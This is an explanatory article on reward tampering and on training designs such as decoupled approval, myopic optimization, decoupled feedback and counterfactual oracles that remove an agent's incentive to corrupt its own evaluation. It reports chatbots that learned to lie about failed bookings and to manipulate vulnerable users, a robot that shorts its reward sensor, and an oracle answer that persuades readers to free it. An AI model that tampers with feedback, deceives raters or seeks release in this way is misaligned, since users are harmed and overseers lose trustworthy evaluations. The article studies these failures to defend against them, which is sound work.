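# Decoupled approval and counterfactual feedback: training AI agents that cannot influence their own evaluation

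## How an agent can come to influence its own evaluation

An agent trained on feedback in the usual way can sometimes raise its scores by changing the person or machine that produces them, which AI safety researchers call tampering. For example, a chatbot might flatter its raters to get higher scores, and a program with access to its scoring system might edit its own score. Decoupled approval and counterfactual feedback are training methods that address this weakness. They leave the scoring system in place but change the training so that the action being judged has no influence on the judgment, and the agent gains nothing by tampering. Most of the theory dates from 2017 to 2021, when the agents available for experiments were small.

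### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the *agent*, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the *state* of its surroundings (for a chess program, the position on the board) and picks an *action*. A number then arrives, the *reward*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each state, and training adjusts that rule so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Policy gradient methods, a common family, use an update of this form:

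θ ← θ + α · R · ∇θ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, π(a | s) for the probability of action a in state s, and α for a small step size. The gradient term is the direction to move θ to increase the probability of action a. R is the reward credited to the action. A large positive R moves θ further in that direction, and a negative R moves it the opposite way. The update is the same regardless of why R was large.

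Designers choose what goes into R. They usually credit an action with all the rewards that follow it, R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This lets a chess program learn to make a sacrifice whose benefit comes ten moves later.

The textbook version also assumes that the agent receives the reward the designer meant to send. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It is reasonable for a simulated game whose reward channel sits outside the game world, but much less so when the reward comes from a person the agent talks to all day.

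### The personal assistant

Kumar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an automated personal assistant. The state describes the world, including the user and their frame of mind. The actions include moving a cursor and sending text to an application. For feedback, the designers ask the user how satisfied they are and train the assistant on the answers.

The obvious way for such an assistant to earn better ratings is to do its job better. But it could also alter the record, for instance by replacing the program that collects the ratings with one that always reports the maximum. Or it could alter the user. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, the assistant gets its user dependent on addictive games, which makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy, so the ratings go up. The user gives these higher ratings honestly, even though the assistant obtained them by changing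 the user.

To distinguish these cases, Kumar and colleagues define the *true feedback* as what the user would report based on idealized preferences, before any manipulation. The *observed feedback* is what is received, and the *corruption function* is the rule that turns true feedback into observed feedback. This function depends on the user's mental state and information, so a lie that leaves the user wrongly contented also counts as tampering.

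Ordinary training can't separate the feedback an action deserves from the distortion added to it. Suppose that tidying the inbox deserves a 7 and gets a 7. Recommending the game deserves a 2, but it leaves the user in a mood that adds 6 points to any rating, so it gets an 8. The update uses only the 7 and the 8, so over time the agent learns to recommend the game. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) shows that, in the simple case where corruption adds a fixed amount in each state, a standard algorithm maximizes the true feedback for an action plus the expected distortion in the state that the action leads to. If the distortions are large compared with the differences in true feedback, they determine what the agent learns.

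An assistant can come to influence its own evaluation without planning to. An assistant that recommends content will ordinarily recommend some political content, and some of that will polarize users. If polarized users give higher ratings, the training update reinforces the recommendations that polarized them.

Tampering is narrower than *reward hacking*, the general term for getting reward in unintended ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into exploiting a flawed score and exploiting gaps in the environment, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy. The more relevant distinction here comes from *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which separates using loopholes in the reward function from manipulating the process that produces the reward. If users sincerely prefer flattery, and would have said so before they met the assistant, then an assistant that flatters them is exploiting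 a flawed score. Designs against tampering don't prevent this, because they are built on the assumption that the unmanipulated evaluator's feedback is worth having.

Companies do train on ratings of this kind. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT and that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" in one update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions; the company released it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model (a program that predicts ratings) for the Meta AI chatbot, built from a million examples of whether a user had given a reply a "Love" reaction. It was used alongside separate reward models for helpfulness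 and safety.

In a controlled experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model that already had safety training, on the approval of simulated users. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed out of the user's sight. Users rated the chatbot badly when it admitted the error, and it learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In a task modelled on therapy, it learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who would reward it. When the experimenters made only 2% of the users susceptible, the model learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with the rest. The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training. Because all of the users were simulated, the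 experiment is limited evidence of how often real people would respond this way, though given the 2% result, the argument holds even if only a few do.

### Capability and incentive

According to Uesato and colleagues, whether an agent tampers depends on its capability and its incentive to tamper. *Incentive* here describes the training method, without assuming that the agent wants anything. A method has a tampering incentive if it reinforces tampering whenever tampering raises the observed feedback.

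One could instead remove the agent's ability to influence the evaluator by isolating the evaluator from it. Robotics laboratories often do roughly this, since the machines that compute the reward are separate from the robot. Training only on data from before the agent starts acting has a similar effect, although Kumar and colleagues expect practical systems to alternate between acting and learning, which makes tampering possible again. Isolation looks hopeless for a personal assistant, because its task is to interact with the user who rates it. To be useful, it must know how the user will respond, and tampering requires the same knowledge.

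Isolation also has to hold against more capable future agents. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) judged that the agents of their day mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, and they did not expect barriers or encryption to keep pace as abilities grew. The first judgment now looks dated. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) lists reward tampering among the behaviors that controlled experiments have since produced in language models, under conditions constructed for the purpose. An agent trained without the incentive to tamper should be safer as abilities grow, because it would gain nothing from being better at finding ways to tamper.

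It is harder to say how much agents can already influence human evaluators. Kumar and colleagues cite experiments in which recommendation algorithms shifted how much people said they enjoyed films and jokes. They also note that most large studies up to 2020 found that recommenders had fairly mild effects on political polarization, in both directions. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), recommender agents that observed only past recommendations and clicks learned to shift users' political opinions to earn more clicks later, but these users were also simulated.

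Removing the incentive to tamper keeps training from encouraging tampering, but does not prevent it. An agent can still tamper by accident, through a random exploratory action or as a side effect of its task.

### The path from action to feedback

Researchers draw a *causal influence diagram* to find out whether a training method has a tampering incentive. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for facts about the world, and diamonds for the quantity the agent maximizes. Arrows show what can influence what. In the assistant's diagram, the action can influence the rating through the finished task or through the user's preferences.

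Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that a diagram with a single decision allows an incentive to control a variable X if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to X and then from X to the quantity the agent maximizes. The agent needs the first part of the chain to control X, and the second to gain anything by doing so.

Their example is a recommender that selects posts and is rewarded for clicks. Posts influence the user's opinions, and opinions influence clicks, so the diagram allows an incentive to change opinions, perhaps by stirring up emotions that make clicking more predictable. They suggest rewarding the recommender for *predicted* clicks instead, using a separately trained model to estimate what the user would click on with their original opinions. The posts may still change the user's opinions, but the diagram no longer has an arrow from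 the changed opinions to the reward. It still has an arrow from posts to predicted clicks, so the recommender learns to offer what the user likes. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If its training data come from people whom earlier posts have already swayed, its predictions will reflect that influence.

A diagram of this kind can rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that influence is possible. It also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. Each missing arrow is an assumption about the world that someone has to defend, and most disputes over particular designs are about these assumptions.

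### Approval and myopic optimization

An action can influence later feedback. For example, an action today may change the user, who then gives better ratings tomorrow. *Myopic optimization* keeps training from rewarding this delayed influence by training each action only on the feedback for that step, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

On its own this would throw away too much. Suppose the assistant has three options on Monday, with the following (invented) scores.

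| Monday's action | Monday's rating | Tuesday's rating | Sum | Approval on Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File the inbox roughly | 6 | 6 | 12 | 5 |
| Ask how the user wants it filed | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Recommend the addictive game | 5 | 10 | 15 | 1 |

Training on the sum of Monday's and Tuesday's ratings reinforces recommending the game, because Monday's recommendation is credited with Tuesday's inflated 10. Training on Monday's rating alone removes that credit, and the game drops to second place. But the questions now rank last, because they are tedious on Monday and their benefit comes on Tuesday, so an agent trained this way never learns to accept a lower rating now for a later benefit.

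This problem can be solved with *approval*, a score for how good an action is with its expected long-term consequences already counted. Uesato and colleagues require only that if the evaluator prefers action a₁ to action a₂ in a given state, a₁ gets the higher approval. A user who can foresee that the questions will lead to a well-ordered inbox approves of them on Monday, and one who can foresee losing a week to the game does not approve of it. Myopic training on approval then teaches the agent to ask the questions. The evaluator now needs the foresight instead of the agent, which is a heavy demand because the user has to understand the situation well enough to rank actions by their long-term consequences.

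Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot in a setting close to the one in the table. Users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, so that more users went ahead. The paper calls this setup unrealistic, but the chatbot gains from an early message that improves later ratings, and myopic training does not credit a message for its effect on later ratings.

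Ignoring later ratings does not help with the false booking confirmation, because that lie raises the rating of the message that contains it. According to Uesato and colleagues, a myopic agent does not go out of its way to create chances to tamper, but it takes the ones it comes across. Myopia also protects less as single actions get bigger. If "plan the user's week" is a single action, the game can have its effect before the assistant receives any score.

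The remaining path runs within a single step, from an action to the score for that same action. Decoupled approval cuts this path by having the evaluator score a different action, drawn independently of the one the assistant carries out. For example, the assistant might recommend the game while the user scores filing the inbox. If the game puts the user in a generous mood, the inflated score goes to whichever action was drawn for scoring. On average, this favors no action over another, provided the mood raises all scores equally.

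The counterfactual oracle, a system that answers questions, gets a reward only in episodes where nobody reads its answer, so the answers that are scored cannot have influenced a reader. Other designs train the agent on the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed a harmless policy chosen in advance, which the agent's actual behavior cannot change. Another approach rotates several learners among several users so that no learner receives ratings from users it has influenced.

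None of these designs works against every possible corruption. For instance, if tampering overwrites all scores with the same constant, the agent can't learn anything about the true feedback from them. Each design therefore has to assume something about how feedback can be corrupted.

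## Feedback about states the agent is not in: the corrupt reward problem of 2017

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves that no agent can reliably learn what its designers want without some assumption limiting how its rewards can be corrupted. It also shows that, under a fairly modest assumption, an agent can recover the true rewards if it gets feedback about states other than the one it is in.

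The paper's running example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum reward. Ordinary training would teach the robot to stand in the shower.

### True and observed reward

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It combines states, actions and rewards with the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function and call the result a *corrupt reward MDP*. Each state s has a true reward r(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent observes

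r̂(s) = C_s(r(s))

where C_s is the corruption function for state s. In the shower, C_s turns every true reward into 1. Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward as it is, and the state is not corrupt. The distortion depends only on the state and the true reward, so a given state always distorts in the same way.

The model covers more than tampering. In another of the paper's examples, an agent trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The agent was exploiting a flawed score, but the model represents this case the same way as the shower example, as a gap between r and r̂, and the theorems hold whatever causes the gap.

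The paper measures performance by *regret*, which is the expected total true reward that the best policy for the agent's world would earn over t steps, minus the expected total that the agent earns. Observed reward doesn't count, so a robot that spends the day in the shower has high regret even though it observes a perfect score. Because the agent doesn't know which world it is in, the paper uses the agent's highest regret across a class of possible worlds.

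### The no-free-lunch theorem

Suppose the class contains every true reward function and every corruption function, with rewards at evenly spaced values from 0 to 1. Then, by the theorem, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image.

1. Take any world, with true reward r(s) and corruption function C_s. Turn its true rewards upside down, r⁻(s) = 1 − r(s), and adjust the corruption to match, C⁻_s(x) = C_s(1 − x). The class contains this mirror world too, since it contains everything.
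2. The two worlds produce the same observations. In the mirror world the agent sees C⁻_s(r⁻(s)) = C_s(1 − (1 − r(s))) = C_s(r(s)), exactly as in the original.
3. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both. In every state it visits, the two true rewards add up to 1, so over t steps the two totals add up to t. If the agent earns G in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror world.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the original, and m the lowest. The policy that earns m in the original is the best one in the mirror world, where it earns t − m.
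5. The agent's regret is M − G in the original and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m whatever the policy is, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.
6. Choose the original world to be the one where M − m is largest. That difference is the largest regret any policy can have anywhere in the class, and every policy has at least half of it in this world or in its mirror image.

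Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0.6 when the robot bakes cakes (the numbers are invented). In one world, the shower is worth 0 and baking is worth 0.6. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 1 and baking is worth 0.4. Ignoring travel time, the regrets over 100 steps are as follows.

| Policy | Regret if the shower is worth 0 | Regret if the shower is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
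| Always bake | 0 | 60 |
| Always shower | 60 | 0 |
| Half the time each | 30 | 30 |

The robot can't get below 30 in both worlds, and it can't find out which one it is in, because the readings are always the same in both. Distrusting the reading in the shower doesn't help either, because the sensor might instead be wrong about the cakes.

Everitt and colleagues don't find the result surprising. If every corruption function is possible, observed reward has no connection to true reward. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that designers must specify the connection they are relying on.

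### A limit on corruption

One natural assumption is that observed reward is never far from true reward. The paper rejects it, because the shower and the lagoon both violate it: the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero. The paper instead limits where corruption can occur:

- the designers have made some set of states safe, and no state in this set is corrupt;
- among the remaining, *risky* states, at most q are corrupt.

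The safe states might be those where the robot is back in the laboratory and its makers have checked the sensor. The agent can know q without knowing which risky states are corrupt.

With ordinary feedback, two idealized agents can still do about as badly as possible under this limit, even when the task is otherwise easy because the agent can travel from any state to any other, stay wherever it likes, and find plenty of states with high true reward. One agent maximizes observed reward. The other treats observed reward only as evidence and maximizes the true reward it expects given that evidence. For both, worst-case regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, it approaches 0.99 out of a possible 1.

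It is more surprising that the agent that uses rewards only as evidence fails. After exploring, it settles in the state that seems best given its prior beliefs. But nothing the agent can observe rules out a world in which that state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Only two states need to be corrupt for this to happen.

Recent work on robust learning often uses a different limit. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) assumes that at each time step, with some fixed probability ε, an adversary replaces the reward with an arbitrary number. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) shows that even this leaves an error on the order of √ε that more data can't remove, by constructing two worlds that can't be distinguished by their contaminated rewards. A fixed probability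 per step suits random faults or an outside attacker better than it suits the shower example, because a robot that has learned to like the shower can get a corrupt reading at every step by staying there.

Some progress is possible without changing the feedback. Everitt and colleagues propose *quantilization*, in which the agent chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, instead of seeking the highest. They tested it in a small grid world with one corrupt square, where the observed reward was 1 but the true reward was 0, and up to four good squares with a true reward of 0.9. With four good squares, a standard learning algorithm averaged a true reward of 0.009, while quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. With only one good square, they got between 0.05 and 0.38.

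Another approach makes assumptions about what corruption looks like. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) tested an agent that looks for "spiky" corruption, roughly rewards that stand out from those of nearby states. In one small environment, this raised the average true reward from 48 to 64 but took about 57,000 training episodes, ten times as many as for the agent misled by the corruption.

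### Feedback about other states

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If the shower's reading is too high, no reading from another state can contradict it. The paper calls such a state "self-aggrandising".

*Decoupled feedback* removes this restriction. When the agent is in state s, it receives the name of a randomly drawn state s′ and a report r̂_s(s′) of the reward of s′ as observed from s. The report is blank if s gives no information about s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every report is blank except the report about the agent's current state. With decoupled feedback, the robot could be in the kitchen and ask a person there whether standing in the shower is good.

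The limit on corruption now applies to the states where the agent receives reports. Reports received in safe states, and in all but q of the risky states, are either true or blank. Reports received in the q corrupt states may be false, whichever state they describe. This assumption fits a faulty sensor well, because whether the sensor is wet depends on where the robot is standing, not on which state the report describes.

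The paper works through the smallest case, which has two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt (q = 1). In both states, it receives reports that state 1 has a reward of 0 and state 2 has a reward of 1. If either report were false, both states would be corrupt, because both gave it. The agent knows that at most one is corrupt, so it concludes that both reports are true.

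| | Reports received in state 1 | Reports received in state 2 | Possible true rewards (state 1, state 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled feedback | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 1) |
| Ordinary feedback | 0 and blank | blank and 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |

An agent with ordinary feedback observes only a reward of 0 in state 1 and a reward of 1 in state 2. It can rule out (1, 0) as the true rewards, because both observed rewards would then be false. The other three possibilities remain because each requires at most one corrupt state.

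### How many reports are enough

In the two-state example, the reports happened to agree. If one state had reported that state 2 was worth 1 and the other that it was worth 0, the agent would have known that one of them was corrupt but not which. The agent needs more sources to be sure of an answer in every case.

Suppose the agent can receive reports about state s′ from n different risky states, of which at most q are corrupt. Any value reported from q + 1 of them must be true, because at least one of those states is not corrupt. At least n − q states are not corrupt, so the true value is certain to get q + 1 reports if n > 2q. With q = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four report the true value even if the other three all report the same false one. With six, the reports can split three to three. Repeated reports from the same state count only once.

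The paper's Theorem 19 turns this count into a guarantee. It requires that

- the class of possible worlds is countable, and the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time;
- corruption obeys the limit above, for some set of safe states and some q;
- for every state s′, *either* the agent can observe the reward of s′ from at least one safe state, *or* it can observe it from more than 2q states.

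Then some way of exploring lets the agent learn the true reward of every state in a finite expected number of steps. If a safe source reports a state's reward, that source is enough and no vote is needed.

In the proof, the agent explores by random walk until it has received every available report in every state. The expected time this takes is at most 4D·|A|^(2D)·|S|³, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions, and D the longest expected travel time between two states by the fastest route. For a world with 25 states, 4 actions and D = 5, the bound is about 330 billion steps, so the theorem shows that the data are sufficient but doesn't provide a practical way to collect them. Everitt and colleagues note that slightly weaker conditions would suffice if the agent worked out which states are corrupt and then ignored all reports it received there.

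Theorem 20 shows that, under the same conditions, the agent that uses feedback as evidence about true reward has worst-case regret per step that goes to zero as the number of steps grows. With ordinary feedback, the same agent could have nearly the worst regret possible. The proof constructs a strategy that explores until it knows the true rewards and then uses a standard learning algorithm, whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps. The evidence-using agent minimizes expected regret across all the worlds it considers possible, so it can't fall behind that strategy by a constant amount per step in any of them.

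This guarantee assumes an ideal reasoner, so it doesn't cover an agent that is trained simply to maximize the numbers it receives or that reasons badly about its sources. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) tested whether language models could use one extra piece of evidence to diagnose a corrupted reward channel. In the game, one of two buttons earns a point, and after four rounds the scorekeeper's reports may reverse, either because the buttons have swapped or because the scorekeeper has started to lie. The prompt includes an independent record of the true score from one round, which is enough to tell the two cases apart. Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also called an honest one a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. After correctly identifying a liar, it usually still followed the liar's report about a new pair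 of buttons. The models date from 2024 and had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so current models may well do better.

### Watching people, reading stories and asking for evaluations

By around 2016, researchers had proposed several ways for an agent to learn what people value other than from a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues compare three of them by how many states, and which ones, can give the agent information about a given state.

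In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, the agent watches a person who knows the true reward and infers the reward from the person's actions. If the person goes left, what lies to the left is probably better than what lies to the right. In *learning values from stories*, the agent reads novels, news reports and fairy tales for evidence of what people approve of. In the paper's version of *semi-supervised reinforcement learning*, the agent occasionally receives a careful human evaluation of some situation.

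| Method | Where the agent can learn about a given state | Theorem 19's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | Only in that state | Fail unless nothing is corrupt |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | In states from which it is a few steps away | May fail |
| Learning values from stories | Wherever the agent can hear a story | Can hold, through more than 2q sources |
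| Semi-supervised reinforcement learning | In safe states, such as the laboratory | Can hold, through a safe source |

The paper therefore judges stories and evaluations to be the safest, inverse reinforcement learning to be borderline, and ordinary reinforcement learning to be hopeless. This ranking has little to do with the quality of the information. A person's actions could be much better evidence than a fairy tale, but they provide information only about states near the agent's own. If the agent's perception is faulty there, it may have no other source to check that information against.

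A two-state example in the paper shows how inverse reinforcement learning can go wrong. In state 2, the agent always perceives the human as trying to stay there. The human may indeed prefer state 2, or may prefer state 1 and be trying to leave, with the agent misreading the action whenever it is in state 2. Given the example's probabilities, both explanations predict the same movements between the states. State 1 offers no evidence, because nothing the human does there affects what happens next. If the agent thinks misreading is the less likely explanation, it concludes that the human prefers state 2, stays there forever, and may have the maximum possible regret.

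Some safety researchers argued at the time that an agent which treats human behavior only as evidence has no reason to corrupt it. But if all the evidence about a state comes from that state, the agent can still get stuck there by mistake. "Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" acknowledges that this takes a more contrived example than the shower, so inverse reinforcement learning may be less vulnerable in practice. The paper compares the methods by hand, working from their descriptions, and reports no experiments with decoupled feedback.

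### When one influence reaches every report

The argument depends on q being small. That is reasonable for a sensor that fails in the shower, and Everitt and colleagues say explicitly that they had sensors in mind. They suggest that irrational human behavior and mistaken evaluations need different assumptions.

A persuaded supervisor is a harder case. Suppose the robot convinces its supervisor that robots belong in showers, then asks about the shower from ten different rooms. The ten answers agree, but they are all wrong because they come from the same misled supervisor. The paper notes that an agent with decoupled feedback cannot distinguish a world where nothing is corrupt from one where every state is consistently corrupt.

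Defining the state to include whether the supervisor has been persuaded doesn't by itself make the theorem apply. With ten rooms, there are then 20 states, and the supervisor's answers are corrupt in 10 of them. The theorem then requires more than 20 sources, and only 20 exist. If persuasion is permanent, the robot also can't return to the states where the supervisor hasn't been persuaded, which violates the requirement that it can travel from any state to any other. A safe state would still be enough, but the laboratory isn't safe if the persuaded supervisor works there.

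Adding more evaluators helps only if they don't all go wrong together, and automated evaluators often do. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better and measured how often they made the same mistakes. Their main panel had ten judges (five smaller models, each used with two styles of prompt) but carried only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges, by a standard statistical estimate. Three frontier models from different companies were each right on 91–93% of one test set, but their errors overlapped so much that they amounted to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss for a panel of nine, which did worse than its best single member.

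Nobody was trying to manipulate these judges, so the overlap in their errors comes from ordinary shared blind spots. Theorem 19 allows correlated errors as long as there is a limit on how many sources can be wrong, but shared blind spots make it hard to justify a limit much below the total. If an agent found an argument that fooled one judge, the same argument might well fool the others. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking the judges against a small set of trusted examples, which serves much the same purpose as a safe state.

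Even with decoupled feedback, an agent may still have an incentive to corrupt the sources of that feedback. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, a report they later replaced, consider an agent whose rewards come from a program that keeps learning from human data. If that program has learned from decoupled data that corrupting the data is bad, it will penalize the agent for starting to do so. But they thought that feeding false data to most practical programs of this kind for long enough would corrupt them, and that the later rewards could outweigh the early penalty.

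Everitt and colleagues left open the case where the agent's own actions can change the corruption over time. Uesato and colleagues later studied the case where the agent can influence all of its feedback, using a *corrupt feedback MDP* in which the evaluator scores query actions instead of states.

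## The counterfactual oracle: rewarded only when nobody reads the answer

Decoupled feedback fails when a single influence affects every report, as when the agent persuades the supervisor. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) proposed a way to avoid this for an *oracle*, a system whose only action is to answer questions. In their *counterfactual oracle* design, a random draw hides some answers from everyone, and only those answers can earn a reward.

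An oracle can't act on the world directly, but people act on its answers, and what they do can change whether those answers turn out to be correct.

### Predictions that change what they predict

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) considers someone who asks an oracle for next week's price of a stock in order to trade on the answer. Anyone else who learns the answer will trade on it too, and the trades may move the price enough to make a good forecast wrong. An answer can also make itself true. If a respected oracle predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence, and the company may go bankrupt as a result.

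Long before AI researchers did, economists worried that a forecast could change the outcome it predicts. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can make it false. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani used fixed-point theorems to prove that a forecast can influence an outcome and still be correct. Machine learning researchers now call such forecasts *performative*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which using a trained model changes the data it was meant to predict. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) credits Armstrong and O'Rorke with first raising the concern about oracles.

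A performative question may have no correct answer. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, give a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. Publishing a forecast of 80% then guarantees no outbreak, while publishing 20% guarantees an outbreak, so every possible forecast is wrong once it is public.

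Other questions have several correct answers. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for their reactions, publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% makes that the actual chance of a run. All three forecasts are therefore correct once published, but they have very different consequences for the bank.

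A trained oracle's forecast depends on how its designers score it. They usually use a *proper scoring rule*, a formula that gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its actual estimate. Suppose a forecaster estimates a 70% chance of rain, and its penalty is the squared gap between its forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry). This rule is proper, so reporting 70% has the lowest expected penalty, 0.21, compared with 0.25 for reporting 50% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Using the gap itself as the penalty is not proper, because reporting 70% then has an expected penalty of 0.42 and reporting 100% only 0.30, so the forecaster does better by exaggerating.

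This reasoning assumes that the forecast does not change the 70%. Boeken and colleagues point out that McCarthy stated this assumption in 1956, when he ruled out cases where the forecaster can influence the event, and that most work on scoring rules still relies on it. The bank run example shows what can happen when it is false. The penalties below are calculated by applying squared error to the formula of Oesterheld and colleagues and do not appear in the paper.

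| Published forecast of a run | Probability of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecast that a run is certain receives the lowest penalty, even though it is inaccurate and makes a run more likely than any of the three correct forecasts do.

Expected squared error has two parts. If the forecast is p and the true probability is q, it equals (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first part measures how far off the forecast is, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is, which shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. Normally the forecaster can't change q, so it can only reduce the first part. A performative forecaster, whose forecasts affect the event, can also reduce the second by pushing the event toward certainty.

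Changing the scoring rule doesn't remove the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one where only the honest report gets the best expected score) has cases where the only correct forecast isn't the best-scoring one, even when the forecast has a fairly weak influence on the outcome. For yes-or-no questions, if there is a limit on that influence, they can design rules that make the error as small as they like, but they show that this is impossible with three or more possible outcomes. In their simulations with the quadratic rule, which is equivalent to squared error, the best-scoring forecasts were often off by more than 5 to 10 percentage points.

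### An answer that frees the oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke start from a more pessimistic model. They suppose that one of the oracle's possible answers would persuade its readers to release it, and that a released oracle could get the maximum possible reward. An honest answer can't earn more than that and will usually earn less, so an oracle that maximizes reward will give the answer that frees it, whatever the question was.

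Such an answer may not exist, or an oracle may be unable to find it, but the model assumes that it exists and can be found so that the design's safety doesn't depend on those doubts. Under this assumption, having someone check each answer before passing it on doesn't help, because the checker has to read it. Isolating the oracle's computer doesn't help either, because the answer has to leave the computer to be useful.

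### The procedure

The counterfactual oracle handles each question as a separate episode:

1. People submit a question about something that they will be able to observe later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The oracle produces its answer, o. Nobody sees it yet.
3. A random draw, which the answer can't influence, decides whether there is an *erasure event*.
4. If there is an erasure, people never see the answer. Once the outcome, F, is available, an automatic system compares it with the answer and gives the oracle the reward S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule.
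5. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and the episode ends. Only then do people read the answer.

In step 5, the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so nothing the readers do can affect the oracle's reward. If people read the answer while the episode was still running, a freed oracle might be able to change its reward from zero.

The following table compares the two answers from the pessimistic model, using invented rewards between 0 and 1.

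| Answer | Ordinary oracle | Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Counterfactual oracle, answer erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good forecast | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The answer that frees the oracle | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The dangerous answer earns the ordinary oracle more reward than the forecast does. The counterfactual oracle gets the same reward for either answer when people read it, and less for the dangerous one when they don't, because the automatic system scores it as a poor forecast.

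In their 2019 analysis, Everitt and colleagues use a separate causal influence diagram for each result of the draw. When people read the answer, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, but none runs from the world to the reward, which is always zero. When the answer is erased, an arrow runs from the world to the reward, but none runs from the answer to the world. An incentive to control the world requires an unbroken chain of arrows from the answer through the world to the reward, and neither diagram has one.

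### Why the best answer ignores its readers

The oracle's reward for an episode is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 if there is an erasure and 0 otherwise. Write E for the erasure event, P(E) for its probability, and 𝔼 for an expected value. The best answer follows in three steps.

1. Episodes without an erasure add nothing to the expected reward, so an answer o has an expected reward of P(E) · 𝔼[S(F, o) | E]. The second factor is the average score among episodes with an erasure.
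2. P(E) is the same for every answer, because the draw doesn't depend on the answer. It scales all the expected rewards equally and doesn't change which is highest.
3. After an erasure, nobody has read the answer, so the probabilities of the different outcomes F don't depend on o either. A proper scoring rule then works as intended, and the best answer is an honest forecast of F given E.

With squared error, the score is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², and its expected value after an erasure is

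𝔼[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (𝔼[F | E] − o)²

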